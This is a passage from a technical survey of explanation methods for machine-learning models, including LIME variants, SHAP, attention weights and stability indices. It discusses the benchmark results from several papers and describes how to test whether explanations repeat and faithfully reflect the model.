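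The deletion test checks how an explanation ranks the words, not whether their scores add up. Leemann and colleagues ran it on IMDB film reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews. Their version measures how far the output falls, so a higher result is better.

| Model and reviews | LIME | SHAP | SLALOM, fast version | SLALOM, high-fidelity version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.901 |
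| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.886 | 0.854 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 0.479 | 0.859 | 0.784 | 0.844 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.797 | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.667 |
| DistilBERT, Yelp | 0.746 | 0.854 | 0.813 | 0.642 |
| GPT-2, Yelp | 0.444 | 0.849 | 0.727 | 0.753 |

SHAP, whose scores are additive, did about as well as SLALOM on IMDB and better on average on Yelp. The version of SLALOM designed to predict small deletions ranked words worse than LIME for two of the three Yelp models. Predicting the output accurately evidently does not guarantee a good ranking of the words, and the theorem mostly concerns prediction.

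LIME did badly on GPT-2 with both the IMDB and Yelp reviews. Its additive form alone cannot explain this, because SHAP uses the same form and did well on the same models. Low accuracy is not enough to explain it either. GPT-2 classified only 74% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, but it matched BERT's 88% on Yelp.

### BERT and RoBERTa

Two transformers with nearly the same design can also get very different results from one explanation method. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, first show that ordinary deletion scores cannot establish this, because the best possible score depends on the model. Consider two models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

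$$f_{\text{OR}}=0.7(x_1\lor x_2)+0.3(x_3\lor x_4),\qquad f_{\text{AND}}=0.7(x_1\land x_2)+0.3(x_3\land x_4)$$

Deleting $x_1$ leaves the OR model's output unchanged, because $x_2$ is still there, but lowers the AND model's output by 0.7. Averaged over all four deletions, the largest possible fall is 0.6 for the OR model and 0.925 for the AND model, so a perfect explanation would look worse for the OR model than for the AND model.

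Edin and colleagues rescale each score so that the worst possible order of deletion gets 0 and the best gets 1. For long texts, they use an approximate search to find these limits. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but seldom changed the ranking of methods within one model. Ordinary deletion scores are therefore safer for choosing a method for one model than for comparing models, which is how the wafer study used them with its four backbones.

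They then compared BERT with RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained differently. Both models were trained on IMDB, and the test used 1,000 Yelp reviews. The best method was DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through all the components of a transformer. It scored 0.75 on BERT and 0.44 on RoBERTa, and the other seven methods also did substantially better on BERT.

Edin and colleagues hypothesize that RoBERTa violates the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as independent features, more than BERT does. The averaging argument applies to both models, so it does not explain the gap.

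Some of the gap could come from the rescaled score, which fixes the two ends of the scale but not the score of a random order. In the four-input examples, deleting inputs in random order scores 0.33 on average for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model. If RoBERTa behaves more like the OR model, with several words that can substitute for one another, even a random explanation would score lower on it than on BERT. Random-order scores for BERT and RoBERTa would show how much better than chance each explanation is.

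### Attention weights have no sign

Reading the attention weights avoids fitting a surrogate model, but the weights are never negative. A review might praise "good service" and then complain of "horrible garbage". If the model classifies the review as negative, the attention weights can mark both phrases as important but cannot show that "good service" counted against the prediction.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the part of the input with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score's sign implied. They counted a violation if confidence rose after they removed a part with a positive score. The table shows the share of violations for raw attention and for three ways of combining it with the gradient of the output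 with respect to the attention weights.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In almost a third of the Yelp reviews, the word with the most attention counted against the prediction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention's missing sign. But in the third row, multiplying attention by the size of the gradient reduced violations at least as much as adding the sign did, even though it left every score positive. So attention alone often picks the wrong word, and it also doesn't show whether that word counts for or against the prediction.

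Violations also rose with the number of non-linear layers for almost all the methods tested. That experiment used convolutional and recurrent text models with an attention layer added, so it does not show that the same happens in deeper transformers.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared attention weights with LIME and gradients on a transformer simple enough to analyse mathematically, with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. In their example, every method gave "questionable" a large score, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative. Two summaries of the attention weights ranked "popular" above it. They conclude that LIME and gradient methods, despite their limitations, give more useful insight than attention weights alone. This supports the case for inexact summaries, since LIME is useful here even though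 its linear surrogate cannot reproduce an attention average.

### Large language models

A large language model usually chooses each token of its answer partly at random, so one prompt can produce different answers. Fixing the seed of the explanation method does not remove this variation. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine how this variation affects Shapley values. They remove parts of a prompt and, in their experiments, score each new answer by its similarity to the answer for the full prompt.

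Shapley values normally add up to the full prompt's score minus the empty prompt's, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once and so cancels out. If the model generates a new response each time a prompt is scored, the added and subtracted scores may differ and not cancel.

Suppose the empty prompt scores 0, the full prompt scores 1 and part B alone scores 0.5. Part A alone is scored twice, and it gets 0.6 when the formula calculates A's value and 0.4 when it calculates B's. Both values come out at 0.55, so they add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

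Naudot and colleagues restore the sum by storing the answer to each shortened prompt and reusing it, but the explanation can still change from run to run. If the stored score for A is 0.6, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45. If it is 0.4, A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.55. Like fixing LIME's seed, storing answers preserves one random outcome without making it more representative. Averaging several answers to each prompt would reduce the noise, but the model would have to generate several times as many answers.

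According to the paper, a part of the prompt with no effect gets a score of zero. This holds only if adding the part never changes an observed score, which is unlikely when the answers are random. An irrelevant phrase will usually get a nonzero score, even when the answers are stored.

The other obstacle is the number of queries, since a prompt with 20 parts has over a million subsets. Naudot and colleagues' version with fewer queries removes combinations of parts only within a short window that slides along the prompt. With a window of three parts, it takes at most 144 queries for a 20-part prompt. However, it can give different scores to two interchangeable parts.

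*Shapley in Context* (2026) makes a more favourable case for Shapley values on financial text, where a language model's output serves as a measure of risk. It proves that the values satisfy rules drawn from financial intuition and gives examples in which they identify the sources of a risk. These rules can make the values easier to interpret, but they do not guarantee that adding the values will predict the model's output for an edited text.

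These two papers therefore do not show whether the additive misfit occurs in current large language models. Leemann and colleagues applied SLALOM to two GPT-4 models in 2024, using 500 samples, but only to illustrate that it could run on them. Their main comparisons of SLALOM with linear explanations used transformers with 31 to 124 million parameters.

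## Ways to make LIME repeat, and what each gives up

Setting a seed is the simplest way to make LIME repeat. If a hospital stores the seed, settings, package version and model with each explanation, an auditor can later reproduce the scores exactly. The LIME package continues the same random sequence from one explanation to the next, so the hospital's program must also build a new explainer with the stored seed for every patient.

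A fixed seed hides the random error without reducing it. When Zhou and colleagues explained one breast mass repeatedly, about one run in four put the top two features in the less common order, but a user with a fixed seed would see only one of the two orders. Someone who prefers the less common order could also try several seeds, and ten would give a 94% chance of finding it. Choosing the seed before seeing any explanation prevents this, but the reader still can't tell that the order is uncertain.

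### Drawing more samples

More samples do reduce the random error, but an error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many queries to the model.

In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) timed LIME on Inception V3, a convolutional image network. The time grew in proportion to the number of samples, and a limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100. With about 100 samples, three runs on the same photograph highlighted noticeably different regions. At the same speed, the package's default of 1,000 samples for images would take over three minutes, and 100,000 samples would take more than five hours.

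It is also hard to know in advance how many samples a prediction needs, because that depends on how close together its coefficients are.

### How S-LIME sets the number of samples

S-LIME, Zhou and colleagues' modified version of LIME, tests whether it has enough samples as it builds each explanation. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME checks whether that feature would probably still rank above the runner-up in a fresh set of samples.

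For sample $t$, let $r_t$ be the residual, the part of the model's output that the surrogate does not yet explain, and let $x_{t1}$ and $x_{t2}$ be the standardized values of the leading feature and the runner-up. The lasso prefers whichever feature correlates more strongly with the residual, so S-LIME compares the averages

$$\hat c_1=\frac1n\sum_t r_t x_{t1},\qquad \hat c_2=\frac1n\sum_t r_t x_{t2}$$

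after flipping signs where necessary to make both positive. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of $r_t(x_{t1}-x_{t2})$ across the samples. The gap $\hat c_1-\hat c_2$ then has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$. A gap measured in a fresh set of $n$ samples would have the same standard error, so the two gaps differ by an amount with a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. S-LIME accepts the leading feature if

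$$z=\frac{\hat c_1-\hat c_2}{s\sqrt{2/n}}\;\ge\;z_\alpha$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 if the user tolerates a 5% chance of reversal. If the test fails, S-LIME increases the number of samples to

$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2$$

and restarts the selection from the first feature.

Zhou and colleagues' noise-free example, $y=x_1+0.75x_2+0.7x_3$, illustrates this. By the time the lasso chooses between $x_2$ and $x_3$, it has fitted part of $x_1$, leaving a residual of $0.75x_1+0.75x_2+0.7x_3$. The true gap is 0.05 and $s$ is about 1.80. With 1,000 samples, $z$ is 0.05/0.0805 = 0.62, so there is a 27% chance that a fresh sample would reverse the order. The formula then gives 1,000 × (1.645/0.62)², or about 7,000 samples. In the paper, S-LIME's test was always inconclusive at this step with 1,000 samples, but larger samples could resolve it.

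In practice, S-LIME has to estimate the gap, and the estimate is noisy. In about one attempt in twenty at this step, the estimate would be below 0.005, and the formula would give a sample size above 700,000. Users therefore cap the sample size. If the formula gives a number above the cap, S-LIME draws the capped number of samples and stops testing, so there is no assurance that its explanation will repeat.

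When two features matter equally, S-LIME will usually keep sampling until it reaches its cap and then pick one of the features by chance.

Even an explanation that passes every test can change. If each of five selections has a 5% chance of being reversed and the selections are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one changes. S-LIME also compares the leading feature only with the runner-up. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter test against all the remaining features, but they did not use it because the simpler test was faster and seemed to work as well.

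### What S-LIME achieved

The table gives the average Jaccard index over 20 runs of S-LIME on the tasks where ordinary LIME did badly with 1,000 samples.

| Explained model and cases | Sample cap | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest, one mass | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Breast cancer, random forest, mean of 50 masses | 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
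| Breast cancer, neural network, one mass | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Breast cancer, support vector machine, one mass | 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Sepsis, recurrent network, first patient | 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| Sepsis, recurrent network, second patient | 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis, recurrent network, mean of 50 patients | 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

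For the random forest, only the fifth feature still varied. Mean radius and worst concave points had almost the same effect on this prediction. An index of 0.85 is consistent with one appearing in 14 runs and the other in 6.

For the support vector machine, all 20 S-LIME runs had the same top four features. The average of 0.67 for the top five therefore means that almost no two runs agreed on the fifth feature, even with up to 100,000 samples.

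The improvement was largest in the sepsis results, where the average index for the top five features over 50 patients rose from 0.34 with ordinary LIME to 0.99. Most of the disagreement between LIME runs on this model therefore came from having too few samples.

Zhou and colleagues gave ordinary LIME 1,000 samples and allowed S-LIME up to 100 times as many, but did not report how many S-LIME used. Ordinary LIME might have improved almost as much with as many samples as S-LIME. S-LIME's advantage is that it can stop early on easy predictions.

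### Replacing the samples or changing the fit

DLIME, Zafar and Khan's 2019 variant, removes random sampling. It divides the training data into clusters of similar rows, finds the cluster nearest to the input being explained, and fits a linear model to the real rows in that cluster. The same input, training data and model therefore always give the same explanation.

DLIME requires access to the training data and enough rows near the input. A cluster might contain only 100 rows, while LIME would draw 5,000 samples. The random error in each coefficient would then be about seven times larger if the rows were otherwise similar to LIME's samples. Rerunning DLIME cannot reveal this error because it uses the same 100 rows every time, just as LIME with a fixed seed reuses the same samples.

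OptiLIME, from 2020, searches for a kernel width that balances a close fit against repeatable coefficients, which takes more computation than a single LIME explanation. Zhou and colleagues point out that it does not make LIME more repeatable at any given width. If only a wide kernel gives repeatable coefficients, the user gives up some locality.

BayLIME combines LIME's estimates with a prior, which is an estimate made before drawing any samples. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the prior from explanations of similar inputs, from other explanation methods, or from tests of the model. With one feature and equally weighted samples, the combined coefficient is

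$$\beta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+m}\,\mu_0+\frac{m}{\lambda+m}\,\hat\beta$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from the samples, $\lambda$ measures confidence in the prior, and $m$ grows with the number of samples. Only $\hat\beta$ changes with the seed, so a stronger prior makes $\beta$ more repeatable.

But BayLIME's prior can also make a mistake more repeatable. Suppose two features have true coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09, and LIME estimates each with a standard error of 0.005. The prior puts them at 0.06 and 0.12, and BayLIME gives the prior and the samples equal weight. The combined coefficients then average 0.08 and 0.105, which is the wrong order. The gap between them is now about seven times its standard error, so practically every run will repeat the wrong order.

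A prior of zero for both features would instead halve both coefficients and their errors, so the features would swap ranks just as often as before. Any improvement in the ranking must therefore come from the information in the prior.

BayesLIME, a separate method despite its name, reports how uncertain each coefficient is. Zhou and colleagues call S-LIME its frequentist counterpart because S-LIME needs no prior. For coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09 with standard errors of 0.005, the 95% intervals would run from about 0.09 to 0.11 and from about 0.08 to 0.10. Because they overlap, a reader could see that the order is doubtful, which a ranked list would not show. The user gives up a definite ranking, but the data did not support one. The intervals describe how precisely LIME has estimated its linear model, and they can be narrow even if that model describes the classifier poorly.

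GLIME, from 2023, builds LIME's weights into the sampling distribution, so it draws most of its samples near the input and counts them equally. LIME draws samples widely and then gives distant ones less weight. If the kernel is so narrow that only 50 of 5,000 samples have much weight, LIME's coefficients are about as noisy as if it had drawn only 50. GLIME should therefore help a lot with narrow kernels, but very little with LIME's default kernel for tables, which already gives almost all samples similar weights.

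### Surrogates that are not linear

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares several of these variants with its own, NDT-LIME. NDT-LIME fits a decision tree to the perturbation samples. It then converts the tree to a small neural network, replacing the tree's sharp thresholds with gradual transitions, and trains the network to match the explained model more closely.

The table covers three of the eight datasets. In each pair, the first number is the surrogate's R² and the second is the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs. A similarity of 1 means the coefficients always have the same proportions.

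| Method | Breast cancer | Handwritten digits | California house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME | 0.527 / 0.997 | 0.243 / 0.980 | 0.297 / 0.999 |
| DLIME | 0.435 / 1.000 | 0.285 / 1.000 | 0.260 / 1.000 |
| OptiLIME | 0.559 / 0.980 | 0.305 / 0.968 | 0.298 / 0.987 |
| BayLIME, prior of zero | 0.739 / 0.940 | 0.476 / 0.910 | 0.397 / 0.944 |
| GLIME | 0.825 / 0.996 | 0.510 / 0.990 | 0.465 / 0.999 |
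| NDT-LIME | 0.785 / 0.991 | 0.577 / 0.816 | 0.960 / 0.973 |

The similarities near 1 are consistent with the unstable lists in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, because cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest coefficients. If one run gives coefficients of 1, 0.10 and 0.09 and another gives 1, 0.09 and 0.10, the similarity is 0.9999, although the second and third features have swapped ranks.

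For house prices, replacing the linear surrogate raised R² from 0.297 to 0.960 and lowered the similarity only slightly. For the digits, R² rose from 0.243 to 0.577, but the similarity fell from 0.980 to 0.816. A flexible surrogate does not always fit better. On a second set of house prices, from Ames, Iowa, NDT-LIME had an R² of 0.713, compared with 0.865 for ordinary LIME. The user also loses the single coefficient per feature that holds throughout the neighbourhood.

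The scores for the competing variants call for some caution. Shrinking every coefficient by the same proportion leaves cosine similarity unchanged, so it is hard to see why BayLIME with a prior of zero should repeat less well than ordinary LIME. The paper also tests a method called "sLIME", but describes it as adjusting the size of the neighbourhood, whereas S-LIME adjusts the number of samples. Those results therefore provide little evidence about S-LIME.

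*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME, which draws samples from a ball around the input and fits a line that can bend at several points. Across five datasets, three classifiers and six kernel widths, its average error in matching the model's probabilities was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling with an ordinary linear surrogate, had an error 47.0% lower, so most of the improvement came from the sampling.

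Some of LIME's errors in this comparison look too large to be a fair measure of its fit. For a neural network on the breast cancer data, LIME's root-mean-square error at the default kernel width was 0.985. Because probabilities run from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. Part of the reason may be that the researchers tested every surrogate on samples from the ball, where LEMON and HF-LIME were trained but LIME was not. Their "stability" is the spread of these errors across inputs, so the study does not show whether HF-LIME's explanations repeat for the same input.

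### Sampling at the decision boundary

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) keeps a linear surrogate but fits it where the model's decision changes. It starts with points near the input and changes each one slightly until the model's predicted class flips, then changes the result slightly until the class flips back. This gives pairs of points just on either side of the decision boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to the pairs approximates the boundary.

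Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six datasets with three neural networks each. It had the best fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations and the best stability in 12. But they ran four versions of ABLE, which seems to have given it four chances to win each comparison.

ABLE also measures something different from LIME. If the model rejects an applicant by a wide margin, the nearest decision boundary may be far from the application. ABLE's coefficients then describe what separates acceptance from rejection at that boundary, and small changes to the application may affect the model's output quite differently.

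### A fifty-fold improvement that may be mostly shrinkage

*Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* (Tzionis, Kougka and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent improvement in stability. Its method, AKDE-LIME, gives extra weight to samples whose distance from the input is common among all the samples. The paper tests the method on five kinds of tree-based model that predict a steel plant's energy load from seven measurements. On a random forest, AKDE-LIME's coefficients changed by an average of 0.0006, compared with 0.029 for LIME.

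The paper defines stability as consistency across repeated runs, but its experiment added 5% to 20% random noise to the input before each new explanation. The results therefore mix robustness to that noise with variation from sampling, and do not show how much of the improvement is in reproducibility.

The measure is also unsuitable for comparing methods whose coefficients differ in size, because it averages absolute changes. Dividing every coefficient by 50 would make an explanation look 50 times more stable, and a method that always returned zeros would get a perfect score. Tzionis and colleagues note that AKDE-LIME's coefficients can be as small as 0.000001.

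The researchers' settings would tend to make the coefficients small. They chose the settings that scored best on stability and robustness, which were the narrowest sampling and the strongest ridge penalty they tried. They drew 1,000 samples with a spread of 0.01 standard deviations per feature. If the features are standardized and no sample weighs more than 1, the samples contribute at most 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 to the fit for each feature, against a penalty of 1. The penalty would then shrink every coefficient by at least 90%. Tree-based models make this worse because their output changes only when an input crosses a threshold, and changes this small often won't cross one.

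Tzionis and colleagues used LIME's standard settings in this comparison and did not measure fidelity. Dividing each change by the size of the coefficients, or comparing rankings, would show whether any improvement remains.

In most of these papers, researchers test their own method against ordinary LIME and often tune only their own. An independent comparison that gave each method the same number of queries would be much better evidence.

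### Too few samples, or no good linear summary?

Researchers disagree about what LIME's instability means. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a sampling problem, and leave the user to deal with the choice of settings and the behaviour of the explained model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* focuses more on the surrogate, and argues that near-perfect stability often results from a surrogate too inflexible to follow the model. In their survey, Knab and colleagues list stability and fidelity as separate problems, but add that such problems affect one another and that a slower method can be more stable.

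Zhou and colleagues are right about near-tied features. In the example with coefficients of 1, 0.75 and 0.7, a linear model describes the output perfectly, and with about 7,000 samples the lasso would rarely confuse the last two features. If those two features had equal coefficients, the linear model would still describe the output perfectly, and only the ranking would be misleading.

More samples would not make LIME's ranking repeat for the model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, because the best linear fit gives both features a coefficient of zero. LIME's estimates would typically miss zero by about 0.014 with 5,000 samples and by about 0.0014 with 500,000, but in either case two runs would disagree about the order of the features half the time.

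S-LIME would fail its test and run up to its cap in both situations, so telling them apart requires looking at the size of the coefficients and the R². Tied features in a linear model keep clearly non-zero coefficients and a high R², while in the second model both coefficients shrink towards zero and R² is close to zero.

LIME's explanations can repeat even when the surrogate fits poorly. For the California house prices, ordinary LIME's explanations were almost identical from run to run, with a similarity of 0.999, but the surrogate reproduced less than a third of the variation in the network's output. A poor fit does increase the number of samples needed to make explanations repeat, though. A surrogate that misses the model's output by twice as much as another needs about four times as many samples to separate coefficients that are equally far apart.

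The neural decision tree paper suggests that some variation between runs may help, because it raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help only someone who runs the method many times and can recognize the best result. A doctor who runs it once gets one of the possible explanations at random.

The sepsis model may have both problems. In S-LIME's results, taking more samples removed most of the disagreement between runs. But Zhou and colleagues doubt that a linear model with a few features can approximate a recurrent network, and they do not report how well S-LIME's surrogate fitted this one. A doctor could therefore get the same five features in almost every run without knowing how much of the predicted risk they account for.

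## How to test whether an explanation repeats and whether the method fits the model

Repeatability and faithfulness need separate tests. Repeatability comes first, because a faithfulness score means little for an explanation that the next run will change.

### Preparing the runs

The tester should save the trained model, input, settings and package version, and keep them unchanged until the test ends. Any difference between runs should then come from random draws. Patel computed a hash of the random forest, a short code that changes if any split or leaf value changes, and checked after the last explanation that it was still the same. Patel also chose the settings, measures and thresholds before looking at the final results, so the results could not influence those choices.

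The first test is to send the same input to the model twice. If the outputs differ, the model is itself random, and the explanation method's seed does not control that randomness. The second test is to build the explainer twice with the same seed and compare the two explanations, which should match to the last digit. If they do not, the seed does not control some random step, such as the algorithm that draws the region boundaries in an image.

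The next step is to confirm that two different seeds produce different perturbation samples, because a program that accidentally reuses one seed will show perfect agreement. Patel derived each seed from the repeat number and the input, so no explanation depended on which ones the program had computed earlier.

The next step is to explain the prediction with at least 20 seeds. If one run in ten gives a different result, ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it, and 20 runs have a 12% chance. Even if all 20 explanations are identical, up to 14% of runs could still give a different result, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 identical runs.

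### An invented example

Suppose a network classifies breast masses from 30 measurements, and a user runs LIME on one prediction 20 times, with a different seed and 5,000 samples each time. The user sets LIME to return all 30 coefficients and keeps the five largest from each run. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Runs | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
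| 6 | Texture | Concave points | Smoothness | Radius | Area |
| 4 | Concave points | Texture | Smoothness | Radius | Area |
| 6 | Texture | Concave points | Smoothness | Radius | Symmetry |
| 4 | Texture | Concave points | Smoothness | Symmetry | Compactness |

The 20 runs make 190 pairs. In 66 pairs both runs have the same five features, which gives a Jaccard index of 1. In 84 pairs they share four features (0.67), and in 40 pairs they share three (0.43). The average is

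$$\frac{66\times1+84\times0.667+40\times0.429}{190}=0.73$$

This average does not reflect disagreement over which feature comes first, because texture and concave points are in every list. Texture came first in 16 runs and concave points in four, so only 66% of pairs of runs agree on the top feature.

The signs and sizes of the coefficients need a separate check. Suppose every coefficient below was positive in all 20 runs and had a standard deviation of 0.005 between runs.

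| Measurement | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| Texture | 0.106 |
| Concave points | 0.100 |
| Smoothness | 0.080 |
| Radius | 0.027 |
| Area | 0.022 |
| Symmetry | 0.022 |
| Compactness | 0.018 |

These averages explain the disagreements. Texture and concave points are nearly tied, and the last two places vary among four measurements with small, similar effects. A user could safely report that texture, concave points and smoothness have the largest positive coefficients, without ranking the first two, which would be more informative than reporting the 0.73.

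The user kept all 30 coefficients from each run. If LIME had returned only five, the average for area would probably have been too high, because it would have included only the runs in which area's estimate was large enough to make the list.

### Comparing the score with chance

Two random sets of five features from 30 share $k$ features with probability

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom5k\binom{25}{5-k}}{\binom{30}5}$$

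They share no features 37% of the time, one 44% of the time and two 16% of the time. When they share $k$ features, the Jaccard index is $k/(10-k)$, so its expected value is 0.10. The example's 0.73 is far above chance. With only eight features to choose from, the expected index would be 0.47.

This calculation assumes that the method is equally likely to pick any feature. With LIME, you can avoid that assumption by shuffling the model's outputs among the perturbation samples before fitting the surrogate. Any agreement that remains between runs cannot come from the model.

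### An interval for the average

Each run belongs to 19 of the 190 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.76 for the example, which is too narrow.

Resampling the runs instead of the pairs avoids this mistake:

1. Draw 20 runs at random from the original 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
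2. Average the Jaccard index over all pairs, leaving out any pair that consists of a run and its own copy, since those always agree perfectly.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

For the invented runs, the interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.82, about two and a half times as wide as the naive one.

But it applies only to this one mass, so the whole test needs repeating on many inputs, chosen at random before anyone sees any explanations. If explanations are unstable for 5% of patients, a random sample of 20 patients has a 36% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 60 has only a 5% chance.

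The lowest scores are worth reporting as well as the average, because the average can be good even when one patient's explanation changes every time. Amparore and colleagues plotted the score of each of their 100 cases, which made the very unstable ones visible. An interval around an average over inputs should come from resampling whole inputs, each with all its runs, as Patel did.

### Kendall's W

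Kendall's W summarizes how well many complete rankings agree. For $m$ runs that each rank $n$ features without ties, it is

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of feature $i$'s ranks over the runs and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums. If all the runs agree, W is 1.

Zhao and colleagues, who used W to test BayLIME, give a small example with three runs and four features. The first two features keep their ranks in every run, and the last two swap ranks in one run. The rank sums are 3, 6, 11 and 10, so W is 12 × 41/(9 × 60) = 0.91.

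W would also be 0.91 if the top two features had swapped instead of the bottom two, although most readers would care much more about that swap. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second index, which measures how much each feature's rank varies, gives more weight to features with large coefficients, and is zero when no rank varies. The index is 0.005 in their example, but it would be about 0.21 if the top two features had swapped and their average coefficients were unchanged.

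W also does not reflect the sizes of the coefficients, or their signs if the ranking uses absolute values. Random rankings from $m$ runs give an average W of $1/m$, which is 0.33 for three runs but 0.05 for 20, so values of W from different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

### The Visani indices

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two scores from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average percentage of selected features that two runs share, which is 83 for the invented example. Like the Jaccard index, it ignores order, sign and size. It is also not corrected for chance, so selecting five features out of 30 at random would give a VSI of 17.

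The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares each feature's coefficients across runs. For each feature, it takes the runs that selected that feature and computes a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient in each run. It then calculates the percentage of pairs of intervals that overlap and averages this over the features. If only one run selects a feature, there are no pairs to compare, and the published algorithm would divide by zero.

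Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a 20-feature boosted-tree model of Italian loan applicants. They explained the prediction for one applicant ten times, with seven features per explanation. Selecting those seven features at random would give a VSI of 35. One group of settings scored high on both indices, while a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave unstable explanations.

A high CSI is weaker evidence of repeatability than it appears, because noisier coefficients also have wider intervals. Two intervals of equal width, each extending 1.96 standard errors either side of its estimate, fail to overlap only if the estimates differ by more than 3.92 standard errors. If the standard errors are correct, this happens in about 0.6% of pairs, so the CSI will be about 99 whether LIME draws 50 samples or 5,000.

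The CSI falls when the standard error formula underestimates the noise. This can happen with a narrow kernel because the formula divides by the total number of samples, including those with almost no weight. If only 50 of 5,000 samples carry any weight, the confidence intervals are ten times too narrow and the CSI drops to about 22. With 50 equally weighted samples, the CSI would be 99, even though the coefficients would be no less noisy. The standard deviation of each coefficient between runs is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on this formula.

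Neither index measures how well the surrogate fits the model, so *OptiLIME* (2020) reports R² alongside them.

### Raising the number of samples

If sampling is the only source of randomness, repeating the runs with four times as many samples should halve the standard deviation of each coefficient.

In the invented example, it would fall from 0.005 to 0.0025 with 20,000 samples. Concave points would rank above texture in about 4% of runs instead of 20%. The average Jaccard index for the top five would also rise, but not much above 0.83, because area and symmetry are tied for fifth place.

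If the standard deviation falls as expected but agreement does not rise, the features are probably tied or have no linear effect. A user can tell which from the coefficients and the R². Tied features can be reported as tied, but if the features have no linear effect, a linear surrogate is the wrong explanation.

If the standard deviation does not fall, the variation may come from another source of randomness, such as the model itself, the image regions, or the background rows that SHAP draws from the training data.

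If agreement between repeated explanations rises only modestly as the number of samples grows, the test may just need more samples. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000 and found that agreement increased throughout, but more slowly for pages divided into many regions. Stopping at 1,000 samples could have made this slow improvement look like a permanent limit.

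### Checking the method against known answers

Before testing faithfulness, check that the model has what the method requires, such as gradients, a spatial feature map or a class token. A method can run without errors and still return nothing useful, so explain several inputs and, for an image, two different classes. If the explanations are blank or hardly differ, find out why before computing any scores.

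The next step is to run the method on a model whose local effects are known, using the same settings and training data as for the real model, and compare the scores with the true effects. For tables, the known model can be a short formula with the same inputs as the real one, such as the rule for breast masses that switches from texture to smoothness as the radius grows.

A linear formula is also worth including, as Amparore and colleagues did with their linear classifier. A method that cannot explain a linear model reproducibly is unlikely to do better on a neural network.

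Testing an explanation method on images requires training the model so that the correct explanation is known. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) places a shape and a digit in the same image and trains one network to recognize the shape and another to recognize the digit. When both networks receive the same image, a faithful explanation should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

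Zhao and colleagues used networks with a backdoor, a small pattern planted during training that makes the network misclassify any traffic sign carrying it. They had LIME highlight as many pixels as the pattern contained, then used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the highlighted area and the pattern. Over 500 images, the average was 0.385 for one network and 0.599 for another. Because the two areas are the same size, this means LIME highlighted roughly 56% and 75% of the pattern.

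If a method fails on a test model whose correct explanation is known, that is strong evidence against the method and its settings. Passing the test is weaker evidence in their favour, because the real model may depend on its inputs in a more complicated way than the test model does.

### Randomizing the trained weights

A neural network's weights contain what it learned, so an explanation of the network should depend on them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the explanations from before and after. It randomizes the weights all at once, layer by layer until the whole network is random, or in a single layer while the rest stay unchanged.

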